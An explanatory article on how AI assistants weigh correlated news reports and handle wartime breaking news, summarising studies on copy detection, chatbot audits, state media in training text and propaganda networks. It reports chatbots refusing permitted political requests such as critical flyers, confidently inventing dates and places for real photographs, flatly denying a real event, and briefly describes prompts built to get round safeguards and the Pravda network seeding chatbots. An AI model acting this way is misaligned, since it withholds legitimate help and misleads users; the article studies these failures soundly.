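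Suppose belief starts at 50% and all three articles report a hit. Belief should rise to 65% if the articles are exact copies, 69% at a correlation of 0.6, 74% at 0.3, and 86% if their errors are independent. An agent that counts the engineer once will stop at 65% in every case.

The researchers gave four recent commercial models 2,976 such problems and told them the exact probabilities and which reports shared a source. They then repeated the problems, instructing the models to use only the earliest report from each source. The table shows how far the models' answers typically were from the correct probability, as root-mean-square errors in percentage points calculated from the paper's average squared errors.

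| Model | Independent errors: without and with the instruction | Exact copies: without and with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Under 1, then 21 | Under 1, then under 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Under 1, then 21 | Under 1, then under 1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12, then 21 | 18, then 3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 28, then 25 | No clear change |

Before the instruction was added, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol calculated almost every probability correctly. They followed the instruction exactly, and their answers got much worse whenever the reports weren't pure copies. Claude Haiku 5.5 tended to overcount agreeing reports. It also followed the instruction, which helped it a lot with copies but hurt it when the errors were independent. GPT-6 Luna mostly failed to follow the instruction, but its answers to the problems with independent errors improved slightly. A developer who checked only whether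 each model obeyed would therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion about all four models on the problems with independent errors.

Keeping only the earliest report caused part of the damage, because the first article may be the mistaken one when the three journalists disagree. If errors are independent, taking the majority of each source's reports and counting it as one report would reduce the typical error from 21 points to about 14.

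Shao and colleagues also tried a gentler note, which told the models that copies add nothing, that separate reports from one source may add something, and that they should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. The note did almost no harm to any of the four models, but it helped Claude Haiku 5.5 much less with exact copies than the strict instruction did.

Treating the dozen articles about the power station as a single report is close to right, because they repeat one agency's text. Doing the same with separate interviews with the nurse who counted the wounded would be too strict. An agent that can't tell which situation it is in could calculate its answer both ways and see whether the difference matters.

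### Removing copies before the model sees them

Some models ignore notes about shared sources, so another option is to remove the extra copies before the model reads anything. Metales and colleagues first measured how common copying is. They searched 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 for articles from different outlets that shared most of their five-word sequences, and found a near-copy for 18.9% of the articles. The true share is probably higher, because many of the matching articles weren't in the sample.

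The researchers also labelled 150 of the matching pairs. Of these, 52 were copies of agency stories, 40 came from newspapers with the same owner, and 22 were other licensed content. Another 27 were false matches caused by shared text such as login pages. Removing such text eliminated nearly all the false matches and left the overall figure at 18.9%.

This method found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 600 articles that three language models had reworded. The researchers therefore added a test that compares names, numbers and quotations. If fewer than 40% of those in the later article are new, the test treats the article as a copy. It caught 91% of the rewrites by phi4 and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports about the same event.

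They then inserted true and false claims into real articles, grouped the copies automatically, and showed the judge only one report from each group. The table gives the share of false claims that two of the models accepted before and after this step.

| How the false claim spread | phi4 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reprints | 57%, then 9% | 56%, then 7% |
| Rewrites by a language model | 67%, then 14% | 62%, then 9% |
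| Rewrites with invented details | 67%, then 34% | 62%, then 25% |
| Two sources that agreed to tell the same lie | 62%, then 61% | 30%, then 30% |

The result for reprints is partly circular, because the researchers had used the same text-matching method to find those reprints. Removing copies also reduced the share of true claims that the models accepted. The share fell by about 2 percentage points for phi4 and from 34% to 24% for Llama 3.2, which had been accepting some true claims because they were repeated.

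Removing copies can't help when liars coordinate without copying each other. It also helps little with a model that accepts the first report it reads. In an earlier simulation, removing copies lowered the share of copied false claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted from 75% to only 65%.

That simulation also tested automated versions of newsroom rules. Accepting any claim after three reports let in every copied lie and only a quarter of the true claims. Accepting a claim once two apparently separate groups had reported it still let in 57% of the copied lies, because the detector missed 8% of copies and, with ten copies in circulation, a single miss was enough to look like a second source. This rule also blocked half the true claims, because only one source had reported them.

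### Origins an agent has to find for itself

In most of these experiments, the researchers told the models where each report came from. Shao and colleagues also gave them exact numbers for how strongly the reports depended on each other. In a smaller follow-up, they replaced some of those numbers with a verbal description. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol had both matched the exact answer on all 998 of these problems, but after the change they matched it on only 319 and 435. This wasn't necessarily bad reasoning, since the models had less information, but an agent reading a news article usually has even less information about how reports depend on each other.

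Automatic detection doesn't yet make up for this. The test that caught 91% of phi4's rewrites caught only 17% of the articles that journalists had based on a shared source, such as an agency story or press release. Journalists usually add names and figures of their own, which makes an article look independent. If eleven newspapers each reworked the state agency's dispatch about the power station and the test caught 17% of them, the agent would count about ten origins instead of one. If the agency's claim deserves a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the agent's belief in it should rise from 10% to 14%, but multiplying ten such ratios would raise it above 85%.

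Better text analysis could reduce this error but not eliminate it. Liu and colleagues, like Bara, prove that the text of reports isn't always enough to show whether they share an origin.

Text that names its source isn't conclusive either, because whoever writes a page can also write "independently confirmed" on it. Kawada and Kellis argue that reliable provenance has to come from something the writer can't edit, such as a digital signature that software checks separately. Few news reports include anything like that. An agent knows which web address it fetched a page from, but the address identifies the outlet, not where the claim originated.

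Metales and colleagues suggest using clues that journalists already rely on, including agency credits, datelines, outlet ownership, publication times and shared mistakes. They didn't test whether a model could use these clues. Their judges read only the outlet's name and a sentence stating the claim. No model in these experiments had to open a dozen real articles, find the state agency's name near the bottom of a few, and work out that the others had left it out.

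## How AI assistants have handled breaking news in wartime

Consumer assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok have to find news articles themselves, which these experiments did not test, and people ask them about events within minutes of their happening. Several groups have tested the assistants' answers on live news, including during the Israel–Iran war of June 2025 and the war that began in February 2026.

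Most published tests of AI assistants use false claims, so they measure how often an assistant accepts a false claim much better than how often it rejects a true one. If every claim in a test is false, an assistant that denies everything gets full marks. In the earlier example of 1,000 single-source claims about a power station, 400 were true, and that assistant would have denied all of them.

### Grok in the June 2025 war

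Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into the social network X, where users can tag it under a post and ask whether the post is true. The Digital Forensic Research Lab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* analysed nearly 130,000 of Grok's posts about the conflict from 12 to 15 June 2025. Almost half dealt with misinformation and verification.

One AI-generated video appeared to show Tel Aviv's airport in ruins and reached 6.8 million views. Users asked Grok about it 353 times and got 312 replies. In 31% of its early replies, Grok said the video showed real damage at the airport. It sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute. It also placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, in some cases citing text that wasn't in the video.

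Each user normally saw only one of these answers. A developer could ask a model the same question several times before showing the user anything. Agreement among the answers would prove little, because the runs share most of their errors. But if a third of the answers contradicted the rest, the assistant shouldn't present any of them as fact.

Grok's replies improved after X attached a community note, a correction written by users. Grok cited the note 67 times when saying the video was inauthentic, but it still sometimes called the footage real.

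Grok also said that an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv was real, citing reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. The reports were genuine and were strong evidence that missiles had hit Israel. But they did almost nothing to show that the video was real, because they would have existed whether or not it was fake.

Grok did better with a post claiming that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel. DFRLab examined more than 170 replies about the claim and found that Grok consistently said it couldn't verify it. That was sensible, because nobody outside a few governments could have checked the claim.

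In August 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, ran its yearly audit of ten chatbots. The share of answers containing false information had risen from 18% to 35% in a year, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). In 2024, most of the chatbots declined most questions about news and politics. By 2025, they answered every prompt and could search the web.

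The answers may not have become twice as bad, because a chatbot that declines to answer can't give a false answer. NewsGuard also designed some of its prompts to get round the chatbots' safeguards, so the 35% doesn't measure what an ordinary user would have seen. Going back to refusing would have drawbacks in a war, since a chatbot that won't discuss a strike is no help to somebody whose family lives nearby.

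### Four tests from 2026

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) put 2,100 multiple-choice questions to six chatbots over 14 days in February. The questions came from the same day's BBC reports in six languages. That month, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact began asking several chatbots about the claims it was investigating, just before it published its findings. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) collected answers to 3,135 prompts about politics and current events. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes NPR's mid-July experiment with NewsGuard on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, or by groups aligned with them.

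| Test | What the questions were about | How they were worded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzgun and colleagues, main test | Details in same-day BBC articles | Neutral | 69–96% right |
| Suzgun and colleagues, altered questions | Real events with one false detail added | Leading | 19–70% right |
| Full Fact | Claims online, mostly false, before Full Fact's article appeared | Neutral | 39 major errors, number of questions not given |
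| NPR and NewsGuard | False stories that NewsGuard had already checked | Half neutral, half leading | About three-quarters debunked |
| NewsBench | Politics and current events in general | Mixed | 57–91% of responses free of false claims |

In the main February test, Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% of the questions right, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0%, and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. These are high scores for questions about events usually reported within the previous 24 hours. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the answer options for one day's questions in April, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points.

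Most errors (71.5%) came from searching, when the chatbot either found nothing useful or answered from a different page on the same topic. For example, one question was about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian. The Hindi article it was based on gave 7%, but the model answered from an English-language page that gave 10–12%. Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where the average score was 79%, compared with 89–91% in the other five languages tested. Those five included Arabic, Russian and Turkish, but not Persian or Hebrew.

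An answer counted as right if it matched the BBC article. One question asked how many detainees linked to the Islamic State group had been transferred from Syria to Iraq, a figure that the article attributed to a spokesman. A chatbot that found the figure was marked right even if the spokesman was the only source and had made it up. The scores therefore measure how well chatbots find a published account, not whether they can tell that it comes from a single interested party.

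The February test ended six days before the war with Iran began. The BBC is also easy to find online and widely trusted, but much of the early news from a country under a blackout comes from Telegram channels and state agencies.

### When the question contains the mistake

People often ask about events they have misremembered or only half heard. Suzgun and colleagues imitated this by changing one detail in questions about real events. For example, an article described the nine people rescuers had found dead after an avalanche near Lake Tahoe. The altered question asked about the six survivors instead, and one of the possible answers was the article's description of the dead.

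The table compares results for four chatbots. The figures for altered questions come from four days of English-language news. The researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), gives the full set.

| Chatbot | Right in the main test | Right on altered questions | False details noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 55% | 80% |
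| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 19% | 36% |

Random guessing would have scored about 17%, so GPT-5 did hardly better than chance. It accepted the false detail 64% of the time. Grok 4 noticed fewer of the false details than Gemini 3 Pro or Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but it often found the right facts by searching. Noticing a false detail helps the user even if the final answer is wrong, because the user learns that something in the question may be false.

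Another altered question changed who had made a claim. An article said that the White House had started or completed 53% of the policies in a conservative plan, and attributed this figure to the Center for Progressive Reform. The question attributed it to the Heritage Foundation. In a war, a similar change could make a defence ministry's accusation look like an admission by the other side, which would be far more credible. An agent should therefore check the attribution in a user's question as carefully as it checks the event itself.

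Chatbots did much better on a leading question in the NPR experiment. After Russian shelling damaged a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. Researchers asked several chatbots why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, and all of them challenged the premise.

The difference probably lies in what a search returns. A search for the monastery finds articles that directly contradict the Russian story, while a search for the avalanche finds many that confirm nearly everything in the question. Their writers had no reason to add that the description doesn't apply to the survivors. If a user asks why an American missile killed 30 workers at a power station, an agent may find plenty of confirmation that something hit the station and could easily accept the American missile and the 30 deaths too.

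### New claims and debunked ones

The false stories NPR and NewsGuard used first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, and NewsGuard had already fact-checked each one. Full Fact asked its questions before publishing its own article. Single-source claims in a war are usually at that earlier stage, when nobody has had time to check them.

Full Fact identified 39 major errors in the first five months, 33 of them before publication and six after. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash all accepted a fake image of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a fake photograph of an Iranian children's funeral. Grok also mistook a fire near Glasgow Central Station for an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. After fact checks appeared online, the chatbots corrected some of their answers, but Grok continued to say that the human chain was real.

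The 39 errors don't give an error rate, because Full Fact hasn't said how many questions it asked. It also tested some older models and used a developer interface instead of the apps most people use. OpenAI and Google both objected to this. OpenAI added that Full Fact had sent links to social media posts when it could have sent the images themselves. Google said that when it retested the claims on the Gemini website, the answers "consistently debunked" them. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when fact checks were already available, so it doesn't show how Gemini would have answered on the first day.

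An older study, *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025), measured how much an existing fact check helps. It tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American site PolitiFact had already rated on a six-point scale. On a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, models without web search or extra reasoning scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Web search helped only moderately, even though PolitiFact's articles were online. GPT-4o reached 0.90 when given summaries of those articles. The summaries included PolitiFact's verdicts, so the models mostly had to pick the right summary and copy its answer.

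An AI assistant's high score on debunked claims is therefore weak evidence of how it will handle new ones. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher interviewed by NPR, has found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Wartime censorship creates both conditions.

NPR also found two answers in which a chatbot pointed out that a claim depended on one source. When asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT wrote that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. An agent should likewise point out the shared source when a dozen articles repeat one state agency.

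Researchers asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the claim to the French magazine Le Point, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. Meta AI looked for a second source but didn't check whether Le Point had published the story. The magazine never had. A pro-Russian network had spread a video that imitated its branding.

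All 15 stories in the experiment served Russia, China or Iran, so the results don't show whether the chatbots would challenge a false American, Israeli or Ukrainian claim. Including President Trump's statement in March that Iran had carried out the strike on the school in Minab would have helped test this.

### How scoring can reward overconfidence

*NewsBench* tested newer models than the February audit did, in the versions available on 10 May 2026. Software split each response into factual claims and checked each claim separately.

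| Model | Responses with at least one false claim | Claims per response | Average share of claims judged false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.9% | 13.9 | 0.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.6% | 11.5 | 3.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.1% | 17.0 | 4.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.9% | 19.0 | 3.6% |

The figures in the first column depend partly on response length. A smaller share of Grok 4.3's claims were false than of Claude Opus 4.7's, but Grok made more claims per response, so slightly more of its responses contained an error. The software that judged the claims also used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, so it may have been less likely to flag statements that GPT-5.5 would make, which could explain some of that model's lead.

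Even human experts agreed only moderately about which claims were false, and the software tended to reject some claims that the experts accepted. Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 such disagreements and found that the software's verdict was correct or arguable in 60% of them.

The scoring rule causes a bigger problem for single-source claims. Wilde and colleagues told their experts to mark a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicted it, and to mark ambiguous or disputed claims true. They also judged each claim by what people could have known when the model answered. Under those rules, a model would probably have passed if it had stated on the first night that an Israeli air strike had hit Al-Ahli hospital, because nobody had yet published clear evidence against that claim. It would have scored no better if it had attributed the claim to Gaza's health ministry and said that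 Israel denied it.

The benchmark also scores the sources that models cite. It marks down state-controlled outlets such as Russia's RT and China's Xinhua, but not government websites that publish official records. If a defence ministry's announcement counts as an official record, a model could improve its score by citing the ministry instead of the state outlet that quotes it, even though the claim comes from the ministry in both cases.

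### ChatGPT's denial that the United States had captured Maduro

On 3 January 2026, American forces attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Shortly before 9 a.m. New York time, WIRED journalists asked the free versions of several assistants why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured him, according to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and attributed the user's confusion to causes such as sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. The AI search service Perplexity also denied the events. Claude and Google's assistant did not make this mistake, as Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*.

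As with the Ukrainian monastery, the user asked why something had happened and took for granted that it had. Challenging the premise was right in the monastery case but wrong in the Maduro case. An assistant can't tell from the wording whether the premise is true, so it has to check the news.

WIRED described the denials as expected behaviour, because the training text of the version of ChatGPT it used ended in September 2024. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) argues instead that the software that decides when to search had failed, and calls this a product defect. When CJR's researchers asked the same question on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. The training text is unlikely to have changed in two days, so the cutoff alone can't explain the denial. But two answers can't establish how often the software fails to search, and far more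 coverage existed by 5 January.

Perplexity's spokesperson gave another reason for its denial, saying the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and therefore devoted less computing power to it. This rule is awkward for wartime news because questions about true but astonishing events can look like questions about hoaxes.

ChatGPT was also wrong to treat the lack of a report in its training data as evidence against the capture. That data ended in September 2024, so it would contain no report whether or not the capture happened, which makes the likelihood ratio exactly 1. The user's question was some evidence that it had happened. Suppose the chance of such a capture on any given day is 1 in 100,000, and people are 10,000 times more likely to ask why it happened if it did. The probability that it happened is then about 9% before any search. That is much too high for a flat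 denial, especially when a search takes a few seconds.

Suzgun and colleagues also tested chatbots with search switched off. On the English-language questions, this cut accuracy by 31 to 46 percentage points, but the chatbots still got 51–61% right, well above the 20% they would get by guessing. Most news continues earlier stories, so old information is often good enough. It is least useful for events that nobody expected, so a developer who looks only at average accuracy could underestimate the need for search.

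### When old beliefs outweigh new evidence

An assistant can also find the right report and still disregard it. In 123 of the 1,497 errors in the February audit, or about 1% of all 12,600 answers, the chatbot had the evidence but replaced it with its own reasoning or earlier beliefs. This accounted for 21% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors, or about 28 of its 2,100 answers, and less than 10% of the errors for each of the other chatbots.

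These errors might be more common in a war. Most of the audit's questions concerned details such as a date or a count of people, about which a model has no strong prior belief. A model's outdated belief about who leads Iran would be much stronger. The audit took place too early to test this.

A developer can tell this problem from a failure to search by comparing the answer with the pages the assistant opened. If the assistant opened no pages from that day, it didn't search. If it opened several that contradict its answer, a better search engine wouldn't have helped. Citations alone aren't a reliable check, because among the six chatbots in the audit, those that cited sources more often weren't significantly more accurate.

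### Real photographs with invented histories

In early March, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, posted an aerial photograph of rows of new graves and said they were for girls killed at the school in Minab. Gemini and Grok reportedly attributed the picture to a disaster in Turkey or Indonesia, according to *Incident 1493* in the AI Incident Database, which dates the incident to 17 March. The photograph was genuine. *Mass burial of students in Iran*, by the Indian fact-checking site Alt News, used Google Maps to match it to Minab's cemetery.

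An assistant had good reason to be cautious about the photograph, because it came from an interested party and many other pictures from the war were fake. Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify, quoted in the European Broadcasting Union's *AI on the frontlines*, said by 4 March that the war might already have set a record for viral AI-generated images and videos. *AI on the frontlines* also reports that people were wrongly dismissing real images as fake.

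But "this photograph shows Indonesia" is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. If half of all viral war pictures were fake or mislabelled, an assistant should have been about 50% sure that this one was genuine before checking it, but it would still have had no reason to name another country. It could have answered that the picture came from Iran's foreign minister and that it couldn't confirm the location.

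The chatbots may have repeated a human error. On 3 March an Indian lawyer and influencer wrote on X that the photograph showed Indonesia during the Covid pandemic, and the post had more than 600,000 views when Alt News wrote about it. Nobody has shown that either chatbot relied on this post, and the post wouldn't explain the answer that named Turkey.

Grok had made similar mistakes in 2025. DW reported that it dated a picture of a girl begging for food in Gaza to 10 August 2014 and placed it near Mount Sinjar in Iraq. It also said photographs of a malnourished child in Gaza came from 2016, although a journalist had taken them in July 2025, according to AAP FactCheck's *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot*. In Full Fact's tests, ChatGPT matched the video of the Glasgow fire to footage that an Israeli outlet had supposedly posted on 26 October 2024, and named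 a street in Tel Aviv.

The precise dates and places make these answers more persuasive than they should be. An unlikely detail is strong evidence when independent witnesses agree on it, but a date supplied by a single model has no such corroboration. The detail becomes useful only if it leads to an older page with the same picture. A developer could therefore require an assistant to open such a page before telling a user that a photograph is old.

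When an assistant invents a history for a real photograph, it can also make later searches less reliable. After Grok's answer about the girl in Gaza, many X users repeated it and dismissed the picture as misinformation. Another assistant searching for the image could then have found dozens of people who seemed to agree that it came from Iraq, though all of them had relied on Grok. In Minab, the internet shutdown made it hard for residents to reply that they knew the cemetery.

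### Whether models change their forecasts when news arrives

Users often return to a story as more reports appear, so an agent also needs to revise its beliefs by the right amount. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) tested this with 1,613 cases, each pairing a news item with a question from Metaculus, a website where people publish probabilities for future events. A model gave its confidence first without the news item and then with it. The paper compared this shift with the change in Metaculus users' collective forecast.

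The models usually changed their forecasts too little. The best model matched the direction of the human forecasters' changes (up, down or no change) in only 35% of cases, while choosing at random would match about a third of the time. When asked only for the direction, not a number, the best model matched the human forecasters 49% of the time. Also showing the two larger models every earlier news item made their answers worse, perhaps because they treated old and new items as equally important.

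The test put the models at a disadvantage in some ways. They saw only a short excerpt from one article, while the human forecasters could read anything. The models also answered on a scale from 1 to 10, which was too coarse to show a change of two or three percentage points, even though tiny changes in the human forecast counted. A second measure, based on the models' internal probabilities, avoided that problem but produced similar results. All the models were small and open, with at most 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and much weaker than the leading commercial systems.

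The results seem to conflict with the laboratory experiments in which models too readily accepted wrong answers from a software tool. The tasks and models were different, so both findings could be correct. A developer can't assume that a model generally accepts new information too rarely or too readily, and has to test it on the kind of evidence it will receive.

Newer models are more consistent in at least one respect. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) kept the content of the evidence the same and changed its position or how pieces of it were combined. GPT-5.6 Sol departed from perfectly consistent updating by 0.26 decibans, a unit for changes in odds, and Claude Opus 5 by 0.55. The larger error would turn a belief of 40% into about 43%. The test used scientific findings rather than wartime reports, and a model can be consistent while giving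 every report too much weight.

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) followed two specialised forecasting agents as they searched for evidence. Their forecasts generally improved between the first and last recorded estimates, although greater confidence didn't always mean greater accuracy. In one case, an agent had to forecast whether a price would reach $188 in a particular week. It found a reported high of $189.33 and gave a probability of 98%, but lowered this to 45% after reading the question's timing rules more closely. An agent investigating a strike could make the same mistake with a genuine video of the right building filmed a week earlier.

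### Claims that are still open when the user asks

None of these audits measured calibration on claims that were still unresolved when the user asked. The researchers nearly always had an answer key, such as a BBC article or a completed fact check, and marked responses right or wrong. They didn't ask the assistants for probabilities, so an assistant would have earned no credit for being well calibrated.

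The audits that name their models leave out some of the newest, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, so they don't show how either would handle the first hour after a strike. In the laboratory, both models calculated probabilities almost perfectly when researchers told them exactly how the reports depended on each other. NPR tested the consumer products available in July without naming the versions, so a later test of the same apps could give different results.

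Forecasting tests come closest to what an agent needs, because the models answer before anybody knows the outcome. But questions on forecasting sites have clear rules and a date by which somebody will settle them. A claim about a strike concerns a past event, and the evidence may stay hidden for years.

Researchers could adapt the method by asking assistants for probabilities on the day a claim appears, saving the answers and scoring them as evidence comes in. They would need to score each part of a claim separately, because some parts can be checked much sooner than others. A forecast made on 28 February that something had hit the school in Minab could have been scored within days, once investigators had geolocated the footage. Three years after the explosion at Al-Ahli, researchers still couldn't score a forecast of the death toll.

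## How censorship reaches the text that models learn from and search

An agent asked about the power station starts with a prior belief formed in training, runs a search and writes an answer. A government can influence all three steps without contacting the agent. Its news agencies wrote some of the text the model learned from, and its censors limit which reports a search can find. Its laws, or a developer's wish to do business in the country, may affect what the model will write.

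### State media in training text

Developers collect much of their training text from the open web, where state outlets have an advantage because they are often free to read. Censorship also removes articles that would have contradicted those outlets.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, measured how much Chinese state-controlled media appears in training data. They gathered about 730,000 articles that the government had scripted for newspapers or that an official study app had distributed. They searched for long passages from these articles in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of training text. More than 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12%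 of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still have collected most of them.

The researchers tested whether such text changes a model's answers by giving Llama 2, a small open model, extra training on Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered questions about China more favourably to the government than the original model in almost 80% of cases. Other Chinese text had a weaker effect in the same direction.

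Commercial developers don't publish their training text, so the researchers tested their models by comparing answers in different languages. Nine assistants read unlabelled pairs of GPT-3.5's answers to the same question, one originally in Chinese and one in English. When the question was about China, they judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For other questions, the figure was about 50%.

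A comparison of 37 countries found a similar pattern. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the national language than in English. This is only a correlation, and Iran wasn't among the 37. The published figures come from older models, although the researchers repeated three of their six studies on newer ones.

State media can make up a much larger share of the text in smaller languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that it makes up as much as 17.8% of Uyghur-language web data.

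A model's training text is too old to show whether a missile hit a power station last night, but the model may have learned from it that a certain army never attacks power stations, because that army's government has published the claim thousands of times.

### Search results about Iran

Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer* reports a test that Gazzetta ran in August 2026 with the fact-checking project Factnameh. They put 36 Persian and 12 English prompts about Iranian politics to seven models and collected 1,152 answers. The topics included protests and the nuclear programme, but not the 2026 war. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3 on how far it challenged the Iranian state's account.

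Much of the difference between models came from their search systems. Their average scores differed by at most 0.08 points when all seven used the same search engine, but by up to 0.20 when five of them used their own search systems. Gazzetta and Factnameh missed this in an earlier audit, which they withdrew after discovering that their testing platform had switched some models to another search engine without notice.

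Only 7.6% of the answers sided with the Iranian state. When the models used the shared search engine, Iranian-linked sources made up less than 16% of each model's citations, while outlets funded by foreign governments, such as BBC Persian and Radio Farda, made up 31–33%. Much of these outlets' journalism is serious, but some of the governments that fund them have a stake in the conflict. An agent should check who funds the outlets on both sides.

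Gemini used its own search for 21% of the Persian prompts, compared with 54% of the same prompts in English.

### Pressure on developers

Pressure on developers is harder to study because outsiders usually see only a model's final answers. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from six companies, including Meta, whose content decisions the Board reviews.

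In March 2026, the Board used an Australian internet address to send models English prompts about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these, Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, actively punish some political criticism. The other five, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States, have no laws against such criticism or hardly enforce them. The table shows how often the models refused, based on 13,524 responses.

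| Request | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| A critical protest flyer or satirical poem | 14% | 34% |
| A yes-or-no political opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Material justifying or satirising violence | 94% | 92% |

Gemini 3 Pro, for example, refused to make a flyer criticising Thailand's king and cited Thai laws against insulting the monarchy. The Board warns that models' explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable, and it couldn't tell whether the refusals came from training text, deliberate rules or something else. Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate, so a place's own speech laws can't explain the whole pattern. The prompts didn't ask for facts about a war, so the study doesn't show that these models would withhold news of a strike.

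Alice, a chatbot from the Russian company Yandex, provides more direct evidence. In *Russia's war in Ukraine*, Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports that a researcher asked it in English whether the massacre of civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha was staged, as the Kremlin falsely claims. Alice gave a correct answer, then replaced it with a statement that it couldn't respond. The model could evidently produce the answer, so a later step probably removed it.

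Western governments influence developers too. In July, the US Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy about companies that secretly train models to produce "ideologically motivated distortions". Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, calls the premise speculative. In Europe, *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering Russian state propaganda out of the model's training text, including text from domains under EU sanctions. The developers had good reason to remove sites that publish falsehoods in bulk, but such a filter can also remove a government's admissions against its own interest.

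### The same war in different languages

In *Lost in Translation*, the ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, looked for it in chatbots' answers. From 9 to 30 March 2026, its researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok about the Iran war and antisemitism in English and Persian. They report 800 responses, although eight prompts asked ten times per model in each language would give 640. All four models identified and rejected antisemitism more readily in English than in Persian.

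Some Persian answers in the test were also badly out of date. When the question was whether Americans were dying for Israel in the war, Gemini's English answer mentioned American casualties, but its Persian answer discussed what American involvement might look like if a war began. ChatGPT's English answers contained nearly 300 links, while its Persian answers contained none.

The ADL doesn't know why this happened. A failure to search would explain it, and Gazzetta's later figures for a different version of Gemini make that plausible. The ADL's analysis was qualitative and relied on machine translations of the Persian answers, so it doesn't show how often the models missed the war.

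Factnameh's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it* collected only Grok's mistakes about images from the war, so it can't provide an error rate. Grok said that footage of the strike on the school in Minab showed a 2014 attack in Peshawar, Pakistan. Users also asked it about a video of falling missiles that appeared to be AI-generated. Grok said in English that the video showed real Iranian strikes on Israel, and gave a date, but in Arabic it linked the video to Gaza. Both answers were wrong, so choosing the more plausible one wouldn't have helped.

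Samokhodskyi tested Alice as part of an EU-funded audit that looked for Russian propaganda in six models' answers to seven questions. DeepSeek endorsed Kremlin claims in 29% of its Russian answers and gave misleading facts in 14%, but it was mostly accurate in English and Ukrainian. If he asked each question once in each language, 29% is two of the seven answers and 14% is one.

The language of a question can also change the death toll a model gives. Steinert and Kazenwadel, in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, asked GPT-3.5 about casualties in specific airstrikes. Its estimates were on average 34% higher in Arabic than in Hebrew, according to The Jerusalem Post. GPT-3.5 is now very old, but *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) found that language still changed how three much newer models assessed statements about the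 war in Ukraine.

### Whether propagandists seed chatbots on purpose

Researchers disagree about whether pro-Kremlin websites are successfully planting claims in chatbots' answers, a tactic known as LLM grooming. The main example is the Pravda network. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that its roughly 150 sites republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers but produce nothing original. A hundred of its pages may therefore come from a single source.

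NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that leading chatbots repeated the network's stories in 33% of their responses. Meduza (2025) also cites the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that thinks the network's main target was probably AI systems, not human readers.

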